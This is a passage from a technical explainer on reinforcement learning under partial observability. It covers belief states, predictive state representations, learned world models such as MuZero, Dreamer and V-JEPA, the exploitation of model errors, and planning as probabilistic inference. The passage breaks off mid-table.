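A particle filter can handle this case by representing the belief as a large set of weighted guesses, called particles. At every step it moves each particle at random according to the transition probabilities and multiplies its weight by the probability of the new observation. From time to time it draws a new set, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights. Half the particles can place the robot on the fourth floor and half on the seventh until it reads a sign.

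A neural network that chooses actions needs these particles in a form it can use. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of encoding them on eight tasks, using the same particle filter and learning algorithm throughout. Encodings that allowed the full belief to be reconstructed accurately did not necessarily help the agent act well. Training the encoder to predict a quantity relevant to the task often helped a great deal, but it could hurt performance if the encoder discarded the uncertainty an agent needs to recognize when to gather more information.

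Many reinforcement learning agents have no explicit belief. A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates using the last action and the new observation. A belief update uses the same information, so training might lead the network to compute something similar. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested this on maze and hiking tasks where they could compute or approximate the correct belief. They trained recurrent networks by a form of Q-learning and estimated the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. During training, it rose for variables that mattered to the task and fell for those that did not. Agents with higher mutual information also earned higher returns. Hennig, Romero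 Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, studied a recurrent network as a model of how animals predict reward. They stress that explicit Bayesian beliefs are only one way to cope with hidden states of the environment.

The agent must also plan with its belief. A plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. With three actions and two observations, there are 3¹⁵ (about 14 million) four-step plans and 3³¹ (about 618 trillion) five-step plans. Algorithms can avoid listing them all, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that exact planning in POMDPs is intractable in general. The parcel task is easy because its beliefs reduce to a count. For larger problems, some planners simulate possible futures from the current belief and search as deep as time allows, while other methods train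 a policy in advance.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

Hidden states also make it harder for an agent to learn its model from data, since no one can observe them. The usual method adjusts the model's probabilities to make the data more likely, but *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) notes that this method finds only a local optimum. In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed an alternative, predictive state representations, which describe the agent's situation entirely by predictions about future observations. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) describes a test as a sequence of actions and observations, and the test's prediction as the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. The state is a list of predictions for a few well-chosen tests, from which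 the agent can compute the predictions for all other tests.

For the parcel robot's reports, one test is enough: "look, and the report is A". Let q be its probability. Given either location of the parcel, two looks produce A and then B with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and B and then A equally often. By the definition of conditional probability, the robot can therefore update q as follows:

after a report of "A": q′ = (q − 0.16)/q

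after a report of "B": q′ = 0.16/(1 − q)

Two reports of "A" raise q from 0.5 to 0.68 and then to 0.765. Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.94 would give the same probabilities, but the formulas use only reports. The robot could estimate the 0.16 by counting how often pairs of reports disagree, without representing the rooms.

A predictive state contains only observable quantities, so an agent can learn one through ordinary supervised learning, as *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks* (2018) explains. Some of the resulting algorithms avoid local optima, according to *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations* (2017). But *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) notes that, in the original version of predictive states, an agent that can predict observations may still be unable to predict rewards. A hidden difference might affect the reward without affecting any observation.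 One remedy is to count rewards as observations, but this works only if the agent still receives them when it is in use.

### What a model is a model of

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, August 2026) extends this approach to the agent's own behaviour and distinguishes three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations for any actions the agent might take. A model of the agent predicts its actions for any observations it might receive. A joint model predicts the sequences of actions and observations that actually occur when agent and environment interact. In each kind, a state is a group of histories that lead to the same predictions.

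An environment model and a joint model of the agent and its environment can differ greatly in size. In one example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, the other leaves it alone, and the agent receives a noisy reading after either action. Because an agent could leave the bit alone forever and keep gathering evidence about it, the environment model needs infinitely many states. If the agent always leaves the bit alone once or twice after each reset and then resets it again, the joint model needs only five states. An environment model restricted to the actions this agent takes has six, including one that stands for every action it never takes.

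Similarly, a parcel robot that might keep looking forever needs a belief for every possible lead, but one that opens a door when the lead reaches two needs only five beliefs. A network that learns from its own experience may therefore acquire a compact model that works only for its current policy and could predict poorly once the policy changes. Baltieri and colleagues show mathematically that this is possible, but they do not examine trained networks.

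### Beliefs inside trained networks

Much of the recent evidence about networks comes from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They learn to predict the next token, a word or other symbol, in a sequence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. To predict these sequences optimally, an observer must keep a belief about the hidden state. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For one process, Mess3, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal.

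Shai and colleagues recorded the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to find the combination of these numbers that best matched the correct beliefs. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activations showed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data held out from the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projected points collapsed to a single point.

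In Mess3 the next-token probabilities have much the same geometry as the beliefs, so the network might have represented only the probabilities. The researchers tested this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that matter for predicting later tokens but not the next one. The geometry of the beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

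These networks were tiny, their processes had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the representations. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear regression could recover the correct beliefs, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and model. When the researchers replaced the represented belief with another at the last ten positions, the predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not move predictions to that target.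 But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the experiment does not show whether the rest of the represented belief affects later predictions. The team also chose processes that language models were known to predict well.

Ordinary text has no known hidden Markov model to compare with. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) therefore trains a student model on documents from a teacher model steered by a hidden variable with eight states. The belief about that variable could be read from the student's activations. But a control model that had seen the eight states equally often came within about 0.08 of the student's R², so most of the result may come from recognising the current state, and only a small part from knowing which states tend to follow which.

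*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that produce a sequence together, each responding to the other's output. It proves that if the agents' hidden states start out independent, an observer can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent chooses among three outputs, a joint belief needs 26 numbers, while two separate beliefs need 10. A transformer trained on such sequences kept the two beliefs separate, and linear regression recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent closed about 98% of the gap between the old predictions and the correct new ones. This kind of steering worked less well for some other processes, and merging different outputs into one symbol could destroy the separation.

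## How an agent learns a world model and plans with it

A belief state describes how things probably are now. To choose an action from it, an agent can use stored values or plan with a world model, and the two methods may produce the same behavior as long as the task stays the same. Psychologists distinguish them with reward devaluation, a test related to the maze experiment in which the water was moved. They make an outcome worthless and see whether the animal keeps working for it.

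In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then fed the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced pellets, and they pressed less than rats that had not learned to associate the pellets with illness. Pressing had never led to anything unpleasant, so the rats seem to have combined two things they learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets cause illness. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing regardless, as an agent with stored values would.

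The difference is easy to calculate for a robot at a junction. The robot earns 10 for picking up a parcel in the left room, 6 for picking up a toolbox in the right room, and nothing for turning. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trained Q-learning robot stores 0.9 × 10 = 9 for turning left and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for turning right. Then the parcel becomes worthless. With a step size of 0.5 and no random exploration, the stored values change as follows.

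| | Picking up the parcel | Turning left | Turning right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 9 | 5.4 | Left |
| After one trip | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | Left |
| After two trips | 2.5 | 6.75 | 5.4 | Left |
| After three trips | 1.25 | 4.5 | 5.4 | Right |

The robot makes three useless trips because the change spreads back from the room to the junction one update at a time. A planner stores where each turn leads and what each item is worth. Once it learns that the parcel is worth 0, it compares 0.9 × 0 with 0.9 × 6 and turns right on the next trip.

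Oh (2026) argues more generally, in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, that when the task changes, an agent can keep its world model and replace only the reward. This helps only with changes that the model already covers. If someone blocks the right-hand corridor, the planner will plan to drive through the obstruction until its model is updated.

### Dyna and MuZero

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1991, gives an agent with stored values some of a planner's flexibility. After every real step, the agent updates its values by Q-learning and records in a model which state and reward followed the action. It then picks several past state-action pairs, uses the model to predict the next state and reward for each, and updates its values from these predictions in the same way.

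In the corridor task, the robot's first walk raised only the value of the last step, from 0 to 0.5, but the model recorded all three steps. Replaying them once, from last to first, produces values of 0.75, 0.34 and 0.15, and enough replays bring them to the true values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 without another walk. At the junction, a Dyna robot needs only one trip on which the parcel earns 0. It records that result and replays the trip until its estimated value for turning left falls below that for turning right.

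MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans each time it chooses an action. It learns its own model, whereas DeepMind's earlier Go programs used the rules of the game as a perfect model. One network turns the observations into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third takes a hidden state and estimates its value and which actions are promising.

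MuZero uses these networks to build a tree of possible futures. Each simulation follows promising or little-tried actions down the tree until it reaches a new hidden state, estimates that state's value, and passes the estimate back up to every action on the way. After many simulations, the program generally plays the action that the search visited most. Training uses recorded sequences of real actions to adjust the networks so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match what came later, and the actions rated as promising match those the search favoured. MuZero equalled its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Its training doesn't require the hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the board.

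### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and co-workers, uses its world model mainly for practice. The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) and in *Nature* in 2025. Its world model keeps a recurrent state that summarises the past. One network predicts a compact code for the next image from this state alone, and another, the encoder, computes the code from both the state and the actual image. These two computations resemble the prediction and correction steps of a belief update. Further networks predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself. Training brings the predicted code and the encoder's code closer together, and requires the code to hold enough information to reconstruct the image.

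Without new images, the model can run on its predictions alone. DreamerV3 starts from recorded situations and lets its policy choose actions for 16 steps while the model predicts the consequences. Researchers call such a sequence an imagined rollout. A critic network learns the value of each predicted state, with a target that combines the rewards in the rollout with the critic's own later estimates:

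G = r + γ × [(1 − λ)V(s′) + λG′]

Here G′ is the same target one step later, and the last step of the rollout uses the critic's value alone. If λ is 0, this is the temporal-difference target, and if λ is 1, it counts every imagined reward before relying on the critic. The discount factor is 0.997, so with the same reward at every step, the first 16 steps contribute only about 5% of the discounted return, and the critic has to estimate the rest. The policy then learns from these imagined returns by policy gradient.

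DreamerV3 does not search when it acts in the real environment. It samples an action from its policy, as a model-free agent does. If the parcel becomes worthless, a Dreamer agent must therefore retrain its policy, but it can do so in imagination once its reward predictor is correct.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, using the same settings throughout. On 57 Atari games, it scored higher than MuZero using a fraction of the computation. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, it did better after 100 million frames than IMPALA and R2D2+ did after a billion, though neither agent was designed to learn from less data. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it matched the best specialised agent.

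The hardest test was finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires collecting 12 items in sequence and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent found one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. Training took nine days on a single graphics processor. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT needed recordings of human play and 720 processors for nine days. However, VPT used a mouse and keyboard, while DreamerV3 used the action set of a Minecraft competition and an easier rule for breaking blocks.

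Fifty-eight days of trial and error is acceptable in a game, but not with a robot that can break things. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the next version, Dreamer 4, which learned without playing the game. It trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. A transformer first learned to predict the video from past frames and actions. It then learned to predict rewards and to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as gathering materials and making tools. Finally, the policy practised on imagined rollouts while the world model stayed frozen.

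In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It obtained a diamond in only 0.7% of episodes, but no earlier agent had obtained one from recordings alone. A policy that started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and imitated the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Practice in imagination helped most with the later and harder items.

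Most video has no record of the actions taken in it, so the team also tested how much of the training video needs one. With the players' actions included for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 85% of the benefit of having them all by one measure of image accuracy and 100% by another. It also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two regions of the game for which its training data included video but no recorded actions.

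### Searching for a goal image

Dreamer's predictions can include details that don't matter. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, which no model can predict and a robot rarely needs. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts hidden or future parts of a scene without having to generate images. Its encoder turns each image into an embedding, a grid or list of numbers, and its predictor estimates the embedding of the hidden or future part.

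This creates a problem called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding, so its predictions are always correct but useless. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 takes its training targets from a second encoder, whose parameters slowly follow those of the first. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents collapse more directly, with a penalty that makes the embeddings spread out like a normal distribution in every direction. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

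V-JEPA 2 learned its encoder from more than a million hours of internet video. The team then froze the encoder and trained V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor that takes actions into account, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The robot video included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels.

The goal is a photograph of the desired result. The planner encodes the photograph and the current camera image, then searches for actions using the cross-entropy method. It draws several hundred random actions or action sequences and predicts the embedding each would lead to. It keeps those that end closest to the goal's embedding and draws new ones around them. After ten rounds, the robot performs the first action, takes another picture and plans again. Changing the goal requires only a new photograph, so the system passes a form of the devaluation test.

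The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation to reach goal images. The table shows average success rates.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
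| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results depended on human help. For picking and placing, the robot received two photographs of intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In a separate comparison, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, while a planner using Cosmos, a video-generating model, took four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports this as a speed advantage of about 15 times, which understates the difference because V-JEPA 2-AC also considered ten times as many candidates, making it about 150 times faster per candidate.

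In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta (2026) removed the intermediate photographs and made the predictor much larger. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error on unfamiliar scenes fell along a regular curve as training compute increased, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones. Given a single photograph of the final state, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials and lifted one in 50%, but picked one up and placed it in only 27%.

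### Generated worlds

A world model can also be separate from the agent and serve as its environment. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world from a text prompt and responds as a user or an agent moves through it. NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, the summary of a conference talk, reports that the model runs at 24 frames a second and describes it as a source of unlimited training environments for agents. The first Genie, from 2024, produced two-dimensional worlds at one frame a second.

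Google DeepMind has tested SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, inside Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* explains that the researchers give the goal to SIMA but not to Genie, which predicts only what follows from SIMA's actions. If Genie were also given the goal of finding a red door, it might generate one wherever SIMA looked. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in November that a successor, SIMA 2, had improved itself by trial and error in newly generated worlds, with feedback from the company's language model Gemini. Learned models then supply both the world and the judgement of success, so an error in either can teach the agent something false. The encyclopedia entry *Genie (world model)* reports that the robotaxi company Waymo adopted a version of Genie 3 in February 2026 to simulate rare driving situations.

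The simplest way to test such a world is to have a person attempt tasks in it. The Dreamer 4 team gave a human player 16 tasks, including digging a pit and building a wall, inside several models of Minecraft. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built.

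Memory is another weakness. Dreamer 4 uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Genie 3's visual memory goes back about a minute. A generated world is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can return to something it saw five minutes ago, which may no longer be there.

### Errors that accumulate

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that it is still right after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After DreamerV3's 16 steps, the chance would be about 85%. LeCun has used the same arithmetic in talks to argue against language models that generate one word at a time, but it applies just as well to a JEPA that runs on its own predictions.

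Assuming that errors are independent can make the estimate too favourable or too harsh. When a model trained only on real images makes a wrong prediction, its next input is unlike anything in its training, so another error becomes more likely. But some errors correct themselves. If a model gets the path of a ball rolling into a bowl slightly wrong, it can still correctly predict that the ball ends up at the bottom.

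Short rollouts limit the buildup of prediction errors, provided that they start from many real situations and a critic estimates the rewards that come after they end. Frequent replanning also helps, since each new camera image replaces the predicted state with an observed one. For this reason, Maes and colleagues have the robot carry out only the first few actions of each plan. The model can also be trained on its own predictions, so that it learns to predict well despite earlier errors. Dreamer 4 achieves something similar by adding a little noise to past frames.

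Replanning isn't enough when a planner must look far ahead to choose even its first step. Zholus and colleagues put a kitchen appliance between a simulated robot arm and its goal. With a short plan, the arm moves straight towards the goal and gets stuck at the appliance. Among models trained on two-step rollouts, larger ones weren't clearly better, and one with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. When the team lengthened the training rollouts to ten steps and added sharper images, larger models reliably learned to go round the appliance, while those below 300 million parameters still tended to get stuck.

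Longer plans are also harder to find, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, as it does in POMDPs. Even with a perfect model, a planner can try only a tiny share of them.

### Search finds the model's mistakes

A planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose plans that the model overestimates. Suppose every plan is really worth 0 and the model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten plans will have a predicted value of about 1.5 on average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Comparing more plans raises the predicted value of the chosen plan, but its real value is still 0.

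In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent they had trained to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from shooting, but this did not work in the real game. Researchers call this model exploitation. It resembles the exploitation of a badly written reward, except that the error is in the predicted consequences of actions, and the reward itself can be perfect. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random, so that the agent couldn't depend on a quirk of the model.

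An agent that keeps learning in the real environment can try a plan, find that it works less well than the model predicted, and use the new data to correct the model. An agent that learns only from recordings can't correct its model this way because it can't test its plans.

Engineers therefore often train an ensemble, several models that start from different random parameters. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. Suppose five models rate plan A at 9, 9, 10, 9 and 8, and plan B at 2, 20, 4, 18 and 6. Plan B has the higher average, 10 against 9. If the planner subtracts the standard deviation of the ratings, plan A scores about 8.4 and plan B about 2.5, so it chooses A. To encourage exploration, the planner can instead add a bonus for disagreement. Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if their training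 data have the same gap.

It also helps to keep the search close to the model's training data. V-JEPA 2-AC considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because its training data contain few larger ones. Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for moving too far from the policy that imitated human players. For imitation, it uses recordings in which players completed a task, but it trains the world model's predictions on an unselected sample, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

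### Accurate predictions and poor control

A model can have a low average error and still miss what the agent most needs to know. In a simple video game shown at 64 by 64 pixels, the ball might occupy four of the 4,096 pixels. A model that leaves out only the ball gets 99.9% of the pixels right, but it is no use to an agent that has to hit the ball. Researchers call this objective mismatch, because the model learns to minimise prediction error while the agent needs a high return.

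The most direct remedy is to train the model to predict only what affects decisions, as MuZero does. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave the idea an exact form. A model with predictions r̂ and p̂ is value-equivalent to the environment if, for every policy π and value function V in a chosen set, and in every state s:

Σ π(a | s) × [r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a)V(s′)] = Σ π(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′)]

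In other words, a Bellman update gives the same answer in the model as in the environment, even if the model predicts the wrong states. Suppose that turning right takes the robot to a green room or a blue room with equal probability, and that each contains a toolbox worth 6. A model that always predicts the green room still gives the correct value for turning right.

If someone empties the blue room, though, the true average falls to 3 while the model still predicts 6. A value-equivalent model may have discarded details that were irrelevant to the old reward, so it can lose the ability that made planning attractive in the devaluation test. Adding value functions to the set makes the model more useful for other goals. If the set contains every policy and every possible value function, the model has to match the environment's expected rewards and transition probabilities exactly.

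Evidence from trained agents suggests that general prediction is often good enough. On 14 varied tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the image reconstruction or the reward and value predictions from shaping DreamerV3's internal representation, and found that performance depended mainly on the reconstruction. Zholus and colleagues also found that prediction error was a good guide to success on tasks where a robot can move towards its goal at every step. The appliance test was the exception, at least until the models trained on longer rollouts.

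A JEPA has its own version of the mismatch. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a JEPA as learning which parts of the future are "predictable and relevant", but the training objective rewards only predictability. It rewards predicting a clock on the wall, even though the clock is usually irrelevant. The direction in which a dropped cup will roll may matter a great deal, but it is hard to predict. *VJEPA* (2026) points out that JEPA planners so far have used deterministic predictors, which give a single prediction. If the cup is equally likely to roll left or right, the best single prediction may be an embedding halfway between the two, which corresponds to neither. A probabilistic predictor could keep both possibilities, as a belief state does, but *From Generation to Simulation* notes that researchers have studied this variant only in theory and in toy experiments.

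### Whether scaling a policy is enough

LeCun's case for world models starts from the way people learn. Assran, LeCun and colleagues draw on Craik's idea of an internal model and argue that machines could learn one largely by watching. Video is plentiful, but recordings of robots acting are scarce and rewards are even scarcer. A system that learned how the world works from video would need only a little experience to learn the effects of its own actions. It could then plan for goals it had never met in training. V-JEPA 2-AC learned the effects of a robot's actions from only 62 hours of robot video, which is the best evidence for this argument.

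People who expect scaling up model-free learning to be enough can cite OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which beat the world champions in 2019 after enormous amounts of practice with a model-free algorithm. A model-free policy responds at once, while a planner may need many seconds for each action. There is also no separate model whose errors a search could exploit. A large policy may also develop its own predictive structure, which Oh calls an implicit world model, and one theorem implies that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model of some kind. On this view, engineers gain little by building the model separately.

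The RoboJEPA experiments offer a rough comparison with two policies that act directly on written instructions, π0-FAST and π0.5.

| System | Grasp | Lift | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The direct policies were better at picking up and placing, which is common in the data used to adapt them to the robot, and worse at lifting, which is rare there. Zholus and colleagues suggest that a lack of practice with words such as "lift" may explain the difference. That would fit the general argument, since a planner needs only a picture of the result. But the two kinds of system were trained differently and received their goals in different forms, and the team warns against comparing the figures directly. The two policies also learned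 from demonstrations and not mainly from reward, so their results provide little evidence about model-free reinforcement learning.

The case for learning a model depends largely on how hard experience is to collect and how often the goal changes. When the task is fixed and a fast, accurate simulator exists, a model-free agent can train on a billion frames. A household robot has no such simulator and gets a different request every hour, so the case for a model is much stronger.

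Recent designs combine the two approaches. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) train one model that can either act directly or use its policy to propose actions and then compare their predicted results. *La-JEPA* (2026) uses prediction only during training. Learning to predict the next 32 frames improves the representation its policy uses, but the policy has no access to the predicted future. Such a policy can benefit from what the model learned about how objects move and still be unable to compare two futures when the goal changes.

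## Treating planning as probabilistic inference

A planner normally uses its world model to predict the consequences of actions. With Bayes' rule, it can also infer actions from their consequences. Just as the can-collecting robot could infer the probable state of its battery from a warning light, an agent can suppose that it has succeeded and infer which actions probably led there. This approach, called planning as inference, dates from work by Hagai Attias in 2003. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives it step by step.

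Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so Levine first converts rewards into them. He adds an "optimality" variable to each step, which records success or failure, and sets

p(success | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be above 0. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing which actions are best over a fixed number of steps. The exponential turns the addition of rewards into the multiplication of probabilities. Given success at every step, the probability of a history is therefore

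p(history | success) ∝ p(history) × exp(r₁ + r₂ + …)

Here p(history) is the probability of the history if the agent picks its actions at random. At the junction with a parcel worth 10 on the left and a toolbox worth 6 on the right, both turns start out equally likely. Ignoring discounting, conditioning on success makes the left turn e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as the right, so the agent should turn left with 98% probability.

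### The soft Bellman equation

Longer tasks have too many histories to list, so Levine works backwards from the end. Let β(s, a) be the probability of success at every remaining step after action a in state s, and let β(s) be the same probability before the agent has picked an action. If nothing in the environment is random, then β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × β(s′), and β(s) is the average of β(s, a) over the actions. Levine drops the constant that separates this average from a sum. With Q(s, a) = log β(s, a) and V(s) = log β(s), the two relations become

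Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The first line is the usual Bellman equation without a discount. The second takes a "soft" maximum over actions, which is slightly larger than the true one. At the junction it is log(e¹⁰ + e⁶), or about 10.02. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

π(a | s) = β(s, a) / β(s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Dividing every reward by a number α, called the temperature, makes the policy proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). At a temperature of 4, the junction robot turns left only 73% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the robot almost always picks the best action, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

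This policy maximises the expected reward plus α times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. When the temperature α is 1, the junction robot earns 9.93 on average and its policy has an entropy of 0.09, which add up to the soft maximum of 10.02. The randomness keeps a learning agent trying alternatives, and the same formula lets an observer infer a goal from imperfect behaviour.

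### The assumption of good luck

The derivation needs a change when the environment is random. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that pays 1 or a risky one that pays +3 or −3 with equal probability. The safe action has the higher expected reward, 1 against 0. But the backward calculation now gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ p(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′))

The largest exponential dominates this average. For the risky action, Q is log[(e³ + e⁻³)/2], or about 2.31, so naive conditioning prefers the gamble.

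| | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of success, after subtracting 3 from every reward | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Q from naive conditioning | 1 | 2.31 |
| Naive policy | 21% | 79% |
| Q with the dynamics held fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Repaired policy | 73% | 27% |

The naive inference is mathematically valid. Success in this sense is more common after the gamble, so anyone who hears that an agent succeeded should guess that it gambled. Using this inference to choose an action is a mistake, because an agent that chooses to gamble can't choose the outcome.

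Levine attributes the fault to an assumption that the agent can partly control chance, subject to a penalty. Given success, the probability that the gamble gave a reward of +3 is 99.75%, not 50%. With a coin rigged to match, the agent would average 2.99. Subtracting a penalty of 0.68 for the difference between the rigged coin and the fair one leaves 2.31. Lowering the temperature makes the error larger. The naive Q of the gamble is only 0.44 at a temperature of 10 but 2.93 at 0.1, so an agent set to act less randomly will gamble almost every time.

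The repair is to hold the dynamics fixed and infer only the actions. The agent looks for the distribution over histories that comes closest to the one given success, but considers only distributions with the true transition probabilities. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces a difficult distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. The equation for Q then contains an ordinary average:

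Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The soft maximum over actions stays, because the agent controls its actions. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes a related correction from 2024 by Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which adds an entropy term and recovers plain maximisation of expected reward. Both corrections require the designer to specify what the agent controls. Planning is therefore inference with an extra constraint, and that constraint makes the resulting plan safe to act on.

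### Asking a sequence model for a high return

The same fault appears in agents that never compute a value. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on recorded episodes to predict actions from past states, past actions and the desired return. To use the model, they entered a high return and carried out the predicted actions. They reported that it matched or beat the best model-free methods for learning from recordings on Atari games, OpenAI Gym tasks and the Key-to-Door task.

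A model trained this way learns what agents in the recordings did before they obtained a given return. In recordings of the safe and risky actions above, only the risky action returns 3, and only when it is lucky. A model conditioned on a return of 3 therefore always takes the risky action, which returns 0 on average.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't help. In its example, the recorded episodes contain three actions equally often. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. Among episodes that returned 1, two-thirds used the reliable action and one-third used the gamble. A model conditioned on a return of 1 chooses actions in those proportions and earns −0.17 on average, however many episodes it was trained on. Researchers had overlooked the problem partly because the usual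 test tasks, such as Atari games and simulated walking, involve little chance.

Their theorem states that conditioning a model on a goal can reliably achieve it only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment's random events turned out. A high return usually fails this condition, but a high *average* return for a way of behaving can meet it. Their method, ESPER, therefore sorts episodes into clusters and labels each episode with its cluster's average return. It trains the clusters to help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's next state, so that lucky and unlucky episodes of the same behaviour end up together. The table shows each method's best performance, where 1 is the highest possible expected return. CQL is an established method that learns values from recordings.

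| Task | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
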